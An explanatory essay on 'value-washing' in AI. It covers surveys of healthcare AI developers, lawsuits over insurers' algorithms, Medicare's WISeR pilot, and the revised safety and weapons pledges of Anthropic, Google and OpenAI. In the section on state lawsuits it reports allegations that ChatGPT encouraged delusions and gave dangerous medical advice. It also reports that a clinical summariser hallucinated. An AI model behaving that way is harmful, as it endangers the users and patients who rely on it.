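*Values tensions and values tradeoffs in the development of healthcare artificial intelligence* (Tovmasyan, Weinstein and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports a survey of 185 people who develop AI for health care. Respondents said how much they valued fairness, transparency and profit, and what they would do in three workplace dilemmas.

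In one dilemma, a customer has found that the developer's algorithm works less well for part of the local population, such as an ethnic minority. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to spend the next month on each of three actions:

- warning other customers, which expresses transparency
- pausing the software to gather evidence about how it performs for different groups, which expresses fairness
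- designing a marketing strategy around the product's strengths, which expresses profit

People who cared more about a value were more likely to say they would act on it, but the link was weak. After allowing for attitudes, developers who gave a value the highest score for importance rated the matching action only about 13 points higher than those who gave it the lowest. Their intentions were related at least as closely to what they believed their employer and colleagues expected as to their own values.

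Participants could rate all three actions as likely, even though a company with one month and one team could not carry out all three. The researchers therefore also asked them to pick the most beneficial action. How much participants said they cared about a value had almost no relationship with whether they picked the matching action (a correlation of 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Even their ratings of how likely they were to take each action were only weakly related to their pick (0.09). These results suggest that asking developers what they value is a poor way to predict how they will handle a trade-off, although "most beneficial" is ambiguous because an action can benefit patients or the company.

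Tovmasyan and colleagues expected people who felt a value was their own, rather than something they held out of guilt or fear of punishment, to stick to it when it conflicted with another. They found no evidence of this. People who felt more able to act on a value were slightly less likely to say they would, but this pattern disappeared after the researchers adjusted for seniority, experience and employment.

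On average, the participants were 28 years old and had about two years in the role. The researchers recruited some through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and identified them by their stated education and industry. More senior developers, who usually decide whether to pause a product, might answer differently. Most importantly, everyone was describing an imagined month, so no one had to face the consequences of pausing software.

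Once a tool is in use, clinicians and developers may also want different things from it. In interviews published in 2026 with 11 clinicians who used AI and 10 developers, the developers prioritized efficiency, such as treating more patients and making fewer errors. The clinicians also wanted to protect the relationship between doctor and patient. So few interviews cannot show how common either view is, but they suggest how a developer could consider a scribe successful because doctors see more patients, while a doctor who had hoped for longer conversations is disappointed.

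### Support for a checklist few people knew

Health professionals seem to like the idea of ethics checklists for AI. *Synthetic data and ELSI-focused computational checklists* (Wagner, Cabrera and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of staff at American medical schools and teaching hospitals in the summer of 2023. The researchers invited people who appeared to work on AI or its ethics, and 75 gave usable answers. Developers would use the checklists to disclose, for example, what they had done to reduce bias and whose data they had used. Of the 70 people who gave an opinion, 65 supported the idea, and about three-quarters thought it would improve attention to ethics.

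But 71% had little or no familiarity with computational checklists, so most were endorsing an idea rather than reporting experience. About two-thirds of respondents worried about who would enforce a checklist, and half said it was unclear what would happen to someone who did not use one. A little over a third feared it would feel like "ethics washing", which the survey described as a rubber stamp or a meaningless compliance exercise.

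Only about one in ten of those invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in ethics. If so, the survey overstates support and may also overstate the fear of ethics washing. Wagner and colleagues treat the survey as a source of questions for later research, which seems right for a sample of 75. Respondents could give their opinion of a checklist, but they could not say whether it would change a model.

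### How far to believe the answers

Chief information officers usually have more reason to overstate their hospital's testing than to understate it, because saying that the hospital tests every model makes it look responsible, and nobody asks for the results. Admissions of testing few or no models therefore deserve more trust than claims of testing them all, and the true share of hospitals that test most of their models for bias is probably below 57%. If some local respondents had not heard of tests run at their system's headquarters, that would push the estimate up.

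None of these surveys compared hospitals' answers with their test records. Researchers made a similar comparison in the Copenhagen operating room, and the records showed staff completing far more of the surgical checklist than the videos did. This is a reason not to assume that reported AI tests were completed, although it doesn't show how much hospitals overstate their testing.

Reports of patchy testing fit the case of the care-management software that used cost as a measure of need. Many hospitals used such tools, but it took outside researchers to demonstrate the racial bias in one of them, using data that a hospital already held.

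A respondent might answer yes to "Have you evaluated your models for bias?" just because the hospital held a meeting about it. Exaggerating would be harder if the survey asked for the date of the hospital's latest test, the number of patients in each group, and any change the hospital made as a result. ONC helps pay for the hospital survey, so it could propose those questions for the next one.

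## Health cases brought by regulators, patients and journalists

Survey respondents decide how much to admit, but regulators, courts and reporters can sometimes obtain the contracts, staff targets and warning letters behind a public promise. Those documents often emerge alongside accusations, most of which are still unproven. No court has ruled in any of the following six cases that an organisation deceived patients about AI.

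### Pieces Technologies and its error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells generative AI software that summarises hospital patients' conditions and treatment for staff. Such software sometimes makes things up, which developers call hallucination, and an invented drug dose could hurt a patient. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patients' data in real time, according to a press release from the Texas Attorney General's Office (2024).

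Paxton's office alleged that the figure was "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. The two sides signed an agreement in September 2024, so no court tested the allegation. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces denied any wrongdoing and paid no penalty. Pieces also objected to Paxton's press release, which accused it of misleading hospitals about safety. According to the company's statement in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the agreement dealt only with how it reported hallucination rates and did not mention the safety of its products.

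Pieces must explain what any advertised accuracy figure means and how the company calculated it, unless an independent auditor's findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about known risks and likely misuses, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*. The agreement is due to run for five years, until 2029, though the attorney general can end it early.

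A little arithmetic shows how much evidence the advertised rate would need. If a fraction p of summaries contain a severe error, the chance of checking n of them and finding none is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 in 100,000 and n at 300,000, the chance is about 5%. So if Pieces had checked 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and found no severe errors, it could have been about 95% confident that the true rate was below the advertised limit. Every severe error it found would have raised the number it needed to check:

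| Severe errors found | Summaries to check for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 300,000 |
| 1 | about 474,000 |
| 2 | about 630,000 |

Comparing 300,000 summaries with the patients' records, at five minutes each, would take one person 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. A more ordinary check of 1,000 summaries could find no severe errors even if the true rate were 300 per 100,000.

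Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, enough to sample from. At a rate of exactly 1 per 100,000, about 54 of them would have contained a severe error. The company could also have used software to flag suspicious summaries for people to read, though that would miss any errors the software did not recognise. Neither the press release nor the company's published statement gives the number of summaries anyone checked, and Paxton's office offered no error rate of its own, so outsiders cannot tell from these documents who was right.

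The reported error rate depends as much on the definition of "severe" as on the sample. Pieces had developed its own system for classifying hallucinations by severity because the industry had no standard one. A company can lower its severe error rate by making fewer mistakes or by counting fewer of them as severe, so the duty to publish definitions is probably the most useful part of the settlement. If the allegation was right, this was AI washing, because the claim was about how well the product worked. It would also be value-washing if hospitals took the number as proof of safety and therefore reviewed the summaries less carefully.

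### UnitedHealth and the promise that physicians decide

UnitedHealth Group's stated mission, "to help people live healthier lives", is too general for any single refusal of care to contradict. In its insurance documents, however, the company specifically promised members of its Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people, that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims.

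Families of former UnitedHealth members are suing because they believe an algorithm made the company's coverage decisions. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). The families blame nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with a database of about six million others.

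UnitedHealth replies that the case rests on a "faulty premise" because the company does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that it did not cover Lokken's care after the denial but denies nearly all the allegations of wrongdoing.

According to Potter, the families' complaint about nH Predict alleges that about 90% of challenged denials were overturned, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 patients refused care, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 denials might have been right or wrong, so these figures don't establish the 90% error rate that people often quote from the lawsuit. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but others with equally strong cases may be too ill to fill in the forms.

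High reversal rates are also common among private Medicare plans. In 2023 these plans denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials and won more than 80% of those appeals. The figures cover many kinds of treatment, so the comparison is rough, but they suggest that high reversal rates can occur without nH Predict.

The staff targets seem to be better evidence. According to reporting that Potter cites, naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted, and staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, staff could have balanced a longer stay for one patient with a shorter one for another. Either way, the prediction could have largely determined when care ended,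 even if a physician signed every refusal as promised.

No court has decided whether that happened. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several state-law claims because federal law overrides them, but allowed two contract claims to continue because they depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its own promise. The company then tried to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to the named patients. The court refused, and in March 2026 it ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace physicians' judgement. UnitedHealth did not have to reveal the source code.

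The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) also covers records from UnitedHealth's AI Review Board, including who sat on it. The families' lawyers can therefore find out whether the board ever examined nH Predict and what it concluded.

The same order cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company started using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is evidence that decisions changed. But naviHealth supplied staff and procedures as well as an algorithm, so the algorithm may account for only part of the rise.

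UnitedHealth sought to add a new defence, and the families objected that the deadline for amendments had passed more than a year earlier. In September 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let the company amend its answer and moved the deadline for the families' expert evidence to 14 October (*Minute Entry*, 2026). As of that month, the court had not certified the case as a class action, so it could not yet decide the claims of the other patients the families hope to represent.

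### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna, another large insurer, faces a lawsuit over its PxDx system, which compares the treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and flags mismatches. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna doctors had used it to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

The doctors signed refusals in batches, so the average of 1.2 seconds per claim is probably stronger evidence that they left most claims unread than that they read each one in that time. Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, and that it does not deny anyone care because it is applied after treatment. That answers part of the criticism, but a patient can still be left with the bill, and the insurer may still have promised that a doctor would decide whether the treatment was necessary.

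In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to continue. According to Potter, Cigna was still fighting it in September 2026, and the rate of about one refusal a second remains an allegation in court. If the figures are right, the case resembles the earlier example of human review, but with a "refuse" button instead of an "accept" button. The experiments on human review tested whether doctors notice bad advice, which they cannot do for claims they have not opened.

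### Medicare's pilot of AI review

Insurers pay for some treatments only if the doctor gets approval first, a step called prior authorisation. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required this. In 2023 it made fewer than 400,000 such reviews, compared with nearly 50 million by private Medicare plans.

On 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began requiring approval for 13 more services in six states. They include steroid injections in the spine and electrical nerve stimulators. Through this pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, CMS wants to reduce spending on treatments it considers wasteful or of little value to patients. A different private company in each state reviews the requests with the help of AI.

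Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS pays the companies a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, puts the share at up to 20%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*. Medicare's usual claims contractors are paid for the cost of their reviews, so they have no similar reason to refuse requests.

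The agency promised that a human clinician would review every denial, that a company would lose its payment if the patient won an appeal, and that companies with poor scores for speed and accuracy would earn less. But EFF, which obtained the rules for these scores, reports that a low score reduces payment by only 5–10%.

Suppose a procedure costs $5,000 and the company's share is 20%. The company earns $1,000 if it refuses the request and nothing if it approves it. A low quality score would reduce the $1,000 by $50 to $100. The company could lose the full $1,000 if someone appealed and won, but it would keep the money from any wrongful denial that nobody challenged. If patients appealed as often and as successfully as they do in private Medicare plans, the company would lose its payment for about one denial in ten.

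This shows an incentive to refuse, and the records EFF obtained show some of what the companies did. EFF sued for them in March 2026, after CMS failed to answer its request from January, and published about 1,000 pages in September and more than 800 in October. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, introduce the second batch. It includes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March, which Hanson describes:

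| Company and state | Problem CMS raised | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took full responsibility; had fixed most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to providers or patients | Joined late; faults were technical and did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters; questionable patterns of denials | None in the released records |
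| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal not working by the extended deadline | None in the released records |

CMS had publicly given the companies 72 hours to respond. One request in the first batch had gone unanswered for 83 days. Two companies denied more than 20,000 requests between them in the first three months, and Virtix denied more than it approved.

Some of the problems had little to do with AI. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. If it did so, Ohio's early delays came from a system that was supposed to approve every request. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* also traces some delays in Ohio and Arizona to technical faults rather than the AI, though patients wait just as long whichever part of the system has failed.

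The evidence of harm is suggestive but limited. Doctors who filled in a feedback form about Innovaccer described patients crying in pain while waiting for approval. In an April survey, 16 hospitals in Washington State reported that approval alone now took four to eight weeks for procedures that used to take about two weeks from start to finish. But angry people are more likely to complete a feedback form, and Hanson points out that the CMS letters do not establish that anyone lost care they needed. A company that refused half of its requests could have been right to do so if half were for worthless treatments. CMS could settle whether the refusals were justified by having independent doctors review a random sample of them.

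It is also unclear whether the human review works. CMS maintains that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay, according to Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. If that is right, clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or 58%. This would mean that they were not simply accepting its output, but also that the AI was a poor guide to what Medicare should refuse. Nonalgorithmic took the figures from a news report about EFF's October release, so they need checking against the records before anyone relies on them.

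In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before it took effect (Congressional Record, 2026). The decision did not address whether the AI was accurate or whether patients were harmed. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. In early December the pilot is still running under a temporary spending law that expires on the 11th. It is scheduled to continue until the end of 2031. A planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment and MRI scans among the services CMS might add.

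It is too early to call WISeR value-washing, partly because it has clearly changed clinical practice. One of its safeguards, clinician review, would be value-washing if clinicians were signing refusals without reading them while CMS cited their review as protection for patients. Finding out would require CMS to publish, for every company, how long each review took and how often the clinician disagreed with the AI.

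### The panel that reviewed DeepMind

In 2015 the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, gave Google's AI company DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test Streams, an app that DeepMind built. Wagner's early example of ethics washing concerned this data transfer. Streams alerted clinicians when a blood test suggested that a patient's kidneys were suddenly failing. It applied a standard National Health Service formula and did not use AI.

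DeepMind promised never to link the patients' data to Google accounts or products. In 2016 it also appointed a panel of independent reviewers to examine its health work and publish their findings. The panel could commission outside experts, and it published critical annual reports in 2017 and 2018.

In July 2017 the UK's Information Commissioner found that the Royal Free hospital had broken data protection law, partly because it had not told patients enough about how it would use their records. The finding was against the hospital, not DeepMind. The hospital accepted the finding and agreed to change its practices, and it was not fined. DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated how complex the rules on patient data were.

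In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google, and the panel came to an end. Critics saw this as a broken promise. DeepMind replied that the hospitals would still control the data, and that a panel set up for a British organisation was unlikely to suit a global one. Moving the team did not in itself link patients' kidney tests to Google accounts, but the panel appointed to monitor the promise lost its role when patients had most reason to want that oversight.

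A 2019 evaluation by Connell and colleagues found that staff recognised kidney injury faster after the Royal Free introduced Streams along with a specialist response team, but found no immediate improvement in patients' recovery. Google later decided to retire the app. In December 2024 the Court of Appeal in London refused to revive a claim for damages on behalf of the 1.6 million patients, because their circumstances differed too much for one person to represent them all.

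The panel was probably a sincere attempt at oversight, and it did useful work for two years. Its weakness was that the company it reviewed could end the reviews. Anyone assessing a similar body could ask at the start who can close it, and whether the promises it oversees would still hold after a change of ownership or management.

### State lawsuits over ChatGPT's safety

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI, following a lawsuit by Florida in June. They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. On health, they allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped people who were considering suicide or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry,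 according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

The case is less than two months old, and no court has tested its allegations. "Safe" is also a less precise claim than Pieces's error rate. A conversation in which ChatGPT gave someone a fatal drug dose would prove that it was unsafe at least once, but not how often that happens. If it gave dangerous advice in one of every million health conversations, and there were ten million such conversations a day, it would give ten dangerous answers daily. Within a week there would be enough examples for a lawsuit, and the lawsuit could cite the same number of examples if the rate were a hundred times higher.

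OpenAI's answer has a similar weakness. Protections can lead the industry and still be poor if other companies' protections are worse. Useful evidence would include how often the chatbot gave dangerous answers in the company's own tests, and how the company responded to the results. Evidence that staff had warned that the chatbot reinforced delusions, and that the company kept advertising it as safe without acting, would support the charge of value-washing much more strongly than the transcripts alone could.

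### How scandals mislead

Case records are useful for showing what an organisation knew and when. A CMS letter dated 6 February 2026 shows that CMS knew by then that New Jersey patients were waiting well beyond the promised three days. A survey would probably not have established this. Such dates help to distinguish an honest mistake from value-washing.

These records cannot show how common broken promises are. Suppose 1,000 hospitals promise that a doctor reviews every AI recommendation, 50 break the promise, and reporters expose ten of them. The news stories will cover only those ten, and they would look the same if 500 hospitals had broken the promise and reporters had still exposed ten.

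Scandals also expose some kinds of failure more than others. Lawyers need an injured client and a defendant worth suing, so an insurer that stops paying for an elderly patient's rehabilitation is more likely to end up in court than a hospital with a fairness policy that nobody reads. If that hospital leaves a biased alert in place for years, the patients whom the alert misses may never find out. The most ordinary value-washing could therefore be missing from court records altogether.

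Refusals of care also attract more attention when AI is involved. Doctors and clerks refused care long before the nH Predict algorithm existed, but a family turned down by a human reviewer is unlikely to make the technology news. To show that the algorithm caused a high refusal rate, someone needs to compare that rate with the rate for similar patients whose cases people decided without it.

Organisations that check their work can look worse than those that do not. As Nonalgorithmic argues, the public knows about WISeR's failures because the government checked its contractors and kept records that a court case could make public. A private insurer that never audits its software has no such records to release. Judging trustworthiness by the number of scandals would therefore reward organisations for not looking for problems.

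## Cases from technology, hiring and finance

A private insurer can keep its records closed, but technology companies publish many of their promises, and old versions survive in tax filings, web archives and news reports. Outsiders can therefore compare a company's promises from before and after a value became expensive to uphold. In hiring, a law required public evidence of fairness, and in finance, a regulator has penalised false claims about AI.

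### Google's ethics council and researchers

In March 2019 Google appointed eight outsiders to an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was due to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google closed the council nine days after announcing it, saying that the council could not work as planned in the current environment.

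Google's council had no power to stop a project, so the public lost very little protection when it closed. Commercial pressure does not seem to have caused the closure. The charge of ethics washing would be stronger if Google had kept the council for five years with the same powers and mentioned it in every annual report.

Google's treatment of its own ethics researchers is a better test of commercial pressure. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the Ethical AI team, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, a technology that mattered to Google's products. Google wanted the paper withdrawn or its employees' names removed, and said the paper ignored relevant research. Gebru set conditions for staying, which Google treated as a resignation, but she said she was fired. Two months later the company dismissed the other co-leader, Margaret Mitchell, and accused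 her of moving confidential files out of the company.

The episode looks like suppression of ethics research, but Google's explanation could be true, because research managers do reject papers for weak scholarship. Knowing whether Google held papers that praised language models to the same standard would help decide between the two explanations.

### OpenAI's mission statement

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. It used to say it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to Claims Journal (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the mission in the tax form OpenAI released in November 2025 is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", which omits both "safely" and the phrase about financial return.

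OpenAI made its statement more accurate by dropping the phrase about financial return. It had taken investors' money since 2019 through a subsidiary that capped their profits, and in December 2024 it said that it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors providing that much wanted ordinary shares. Keeping the phrase while taking the money would have been value-washing.

The loss of "safely" has attracted more attention but may matter less than it seems, because OpenAI's charter had used almost the same shorter wording since 2018. The company's legal duties also changed, partly because others intervened. Former employees and charities petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the restructuring, and in May 2025 OpenAI said that its non-profit board would keep control (Fortune, 2025). *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* recounts the 18 months of negotiations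 that produced a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission.

Under the terms that Delaware's attorney general accepted in October 2025, the new company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. This promise is more useful than an adverb in a tax form because an attorney general could object if a director broke it. Counting words, as in the study of OpenAI's articles, would have shown the loss of the adverb but not the new duty. Outsiders do not yet know how the board will behave when a safety decision is expensive.

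### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy's if-then commitments, the company would need stricter safeguards if a model became capable enough, for example, to help someone make a biological weapon. PC Gamer quotes the original text as saying that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

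Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now has one list of safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and another of more ambitious safeguards it recommends for the whole industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still current in early December, says of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

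Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. In its current policy, Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

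In exchange, the company promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it would grade itself on. GovAI, a research organisation, notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some of them have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Anthropic cannot easily reply that its promise always depended on what rivals did, because it acknowledges that the old policy applied regardless of them. It also acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses and the rest do not, has not yet arisen. This means Anthropic withdrew the promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it.

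The case against calling this value-washing is that Anthropic announced the change, explained it and left the old versions online. The earlier policy had also affected the company's conduct. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards, including filters for content about chemical and biological weapons, and it says the policy pushed it to develop them. That explanation is the company's own, but the filters are a real change to the product.

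An organisation that openly revises a pledge is not value-washing if it stops taking credit for the old one. A company that expects to break its pledge and stays silent is. But openness does not help an employee who joined Anthropic in 2024 because of its promise to pause. The company could rewrite that promise at any time, so in practice it guaranteed outsiders only that Anthropic would either pause or tell them it had changed its mind.

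Smaller revisions also deserve attention. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of model tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it lengthened the interval to six months. It explained that rushed tests are worse, which is reasonable. If a hospital missed a quarterly check of its sepsis alert by three days and then moved to two checks a year, its safety committee should ask whether the longer interval had led to better checks.

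The company has since held back a model without the old commitment in place. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company delayed its next release by six weeks to strengthen protections, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory. This delayed a release, whereas the old commitment covered training. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so the delay may have cost the company less than it appears.

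### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Political pressure can affect a declared value much as competition does. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google decided not to renew the contract. It then published a list of technologies it would not pursue. The list, quoted by DatacenterDynamics, included surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and weapons or other technologies meant mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people".

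Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. In its place, the company promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

A contract to build software that aims missiles would clearly have breached the old wording, but under the new wording Google could take it if it judged the oversight appropriate. Europe's AI guidelines lost their "red lines" in a similar way.

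Google's leaders argued that democracies should lead the global competition in AI, and that companies and governments that share values such as freedom and equality should work together. This is a serious argument, since a democracy may need AI to defend itself, and some of Google's employees probably agreed with it in 2018. But Fortune (2025) reports that the leaders' blog post did not mention the promises it replaced. This omission makes the revision less open than Anthropic's. The new principles appeared a few weeks after Google's chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration. The timing is consistent with political pressure, but also with an ordinary commercial interest in military contracts.

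Deleting a pledge is not value-washing in itself, because a company can gain little trust from a promise it no longer makes. Google's concern about weapons also changed at least one decision in 2018. The replacement is more doubtful because it allows Google to describe almost any future contract as responsible.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic faced the opposite choice a year later. It had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day version 3.0 of the scaling policy took effect, and gave the company until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic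 Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion.

Within one week, the company gave up one safety commitment and held on to two others when threatened. Anyone who judged it by a general reputation for being principled or hypocritical would have predicted only one of these responses.

The Defense Department declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk on 3 March, and three days later its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. According to Built In, Hegseth had also announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. As of September, officials expected to finish moving all classified AI work off Claude by October. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also describes their first uses of other companies' models.

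The courts have disagreed. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI. Lin wrote of a desire "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" (Fortune, 2026). A separate case concerned a designation under a different law (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In that case, an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. The majority found ample support for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk.

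On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues from the court's record that it will probably agree. Neither ruling settles whether a company should be able to restrict lawful military uses. Someone who thinks elected governments should decide this can accept that Anthropic was sincere and still think it was wrong.

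### Why a costly promise is better evidence

Publishing a value costs almost nothing, so sincere and insincere companies both do it. When keeping the value becomes expensive, the insincere have a reason to drop out. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much difference this makes:

chance the company is sincere = (s × a) ÷ (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

Here s is the share of companies that were sincere to begin with, a is the chance that a sincere company does what was observed, and b is the chance that an insincere one does it. All the figures below are invented, with s set at 50%:

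| What the company did | a | b | Chance it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published the value | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Kept the value at a high cost | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| Kept the value when doing so also paid | 80% | 70% | 53% |

The declaration doesn't help an observer judge whether the company holds the value. Keeping the value at great sacrifice is strong evidence that the company holds it, but that evidence is much weaker if the company profits from keeping it.

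Anthropic's refusal belongs nearer the second row. Anthropic lost a large customer and risked losing others that work for the military, although it may have won some admirers. The six-week delay is harder to classify because the share price rose. The delay may still have been sincere, since investors can also like a good decision, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do if they objected.

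A costly refusal is also better evidence of a company's sincerity than of a changed outcome. The department is replacing Claude with other models, so Anthropic's limits may not prevent any surveillance. Similarly, a medical software company that refused to tune a tool to issue more denials for an insurer would prove its sincerity, but patients would be no better off if the insurer bought the tool from a competitor.

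### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City tried to make employers show evidence of fairness instead of just declaring it. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it every year for differences by race and sex. The employer must also post the results online and tell applicants about the tool.

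The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool picks 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6. Under a rule of thumb in federal employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

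In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these documents as a job applicant would. In the autumn of 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, for up to 30 minutes each. They and the researchers found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). The results were similar among the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, of which 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

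The study cannot show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because the law applies only if a tool's output outweighs every other factor, is the only factor, or overrules other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this test. If two firms buy the same program to score applicants, a firm that gives the score 40% of the weight and the interview 30% needs an audit, while a firm that weights them equally does not. Applicants cannot see the weights, and the city had no power to check them unless someone complained.

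A missing audit could therefore mean that the employer used no such tool, had decided its tool was exempt, was still looking for an auditor, or had an audit and was hiding it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", where outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that fail to. The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company had changed its practice by no longer using its tools for jobs in New York, though it still used them elsewhere.

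Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many of the tools on the market, and possibly most, would fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

The penalties help explain why. Fines apply only if the city acts, and they run from $500 to $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. Posting a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more. An employer with a bad audit therefore probably saved money by not posting it, which differs from the usual problem with disclosure, where employers file forms that nobody reads.

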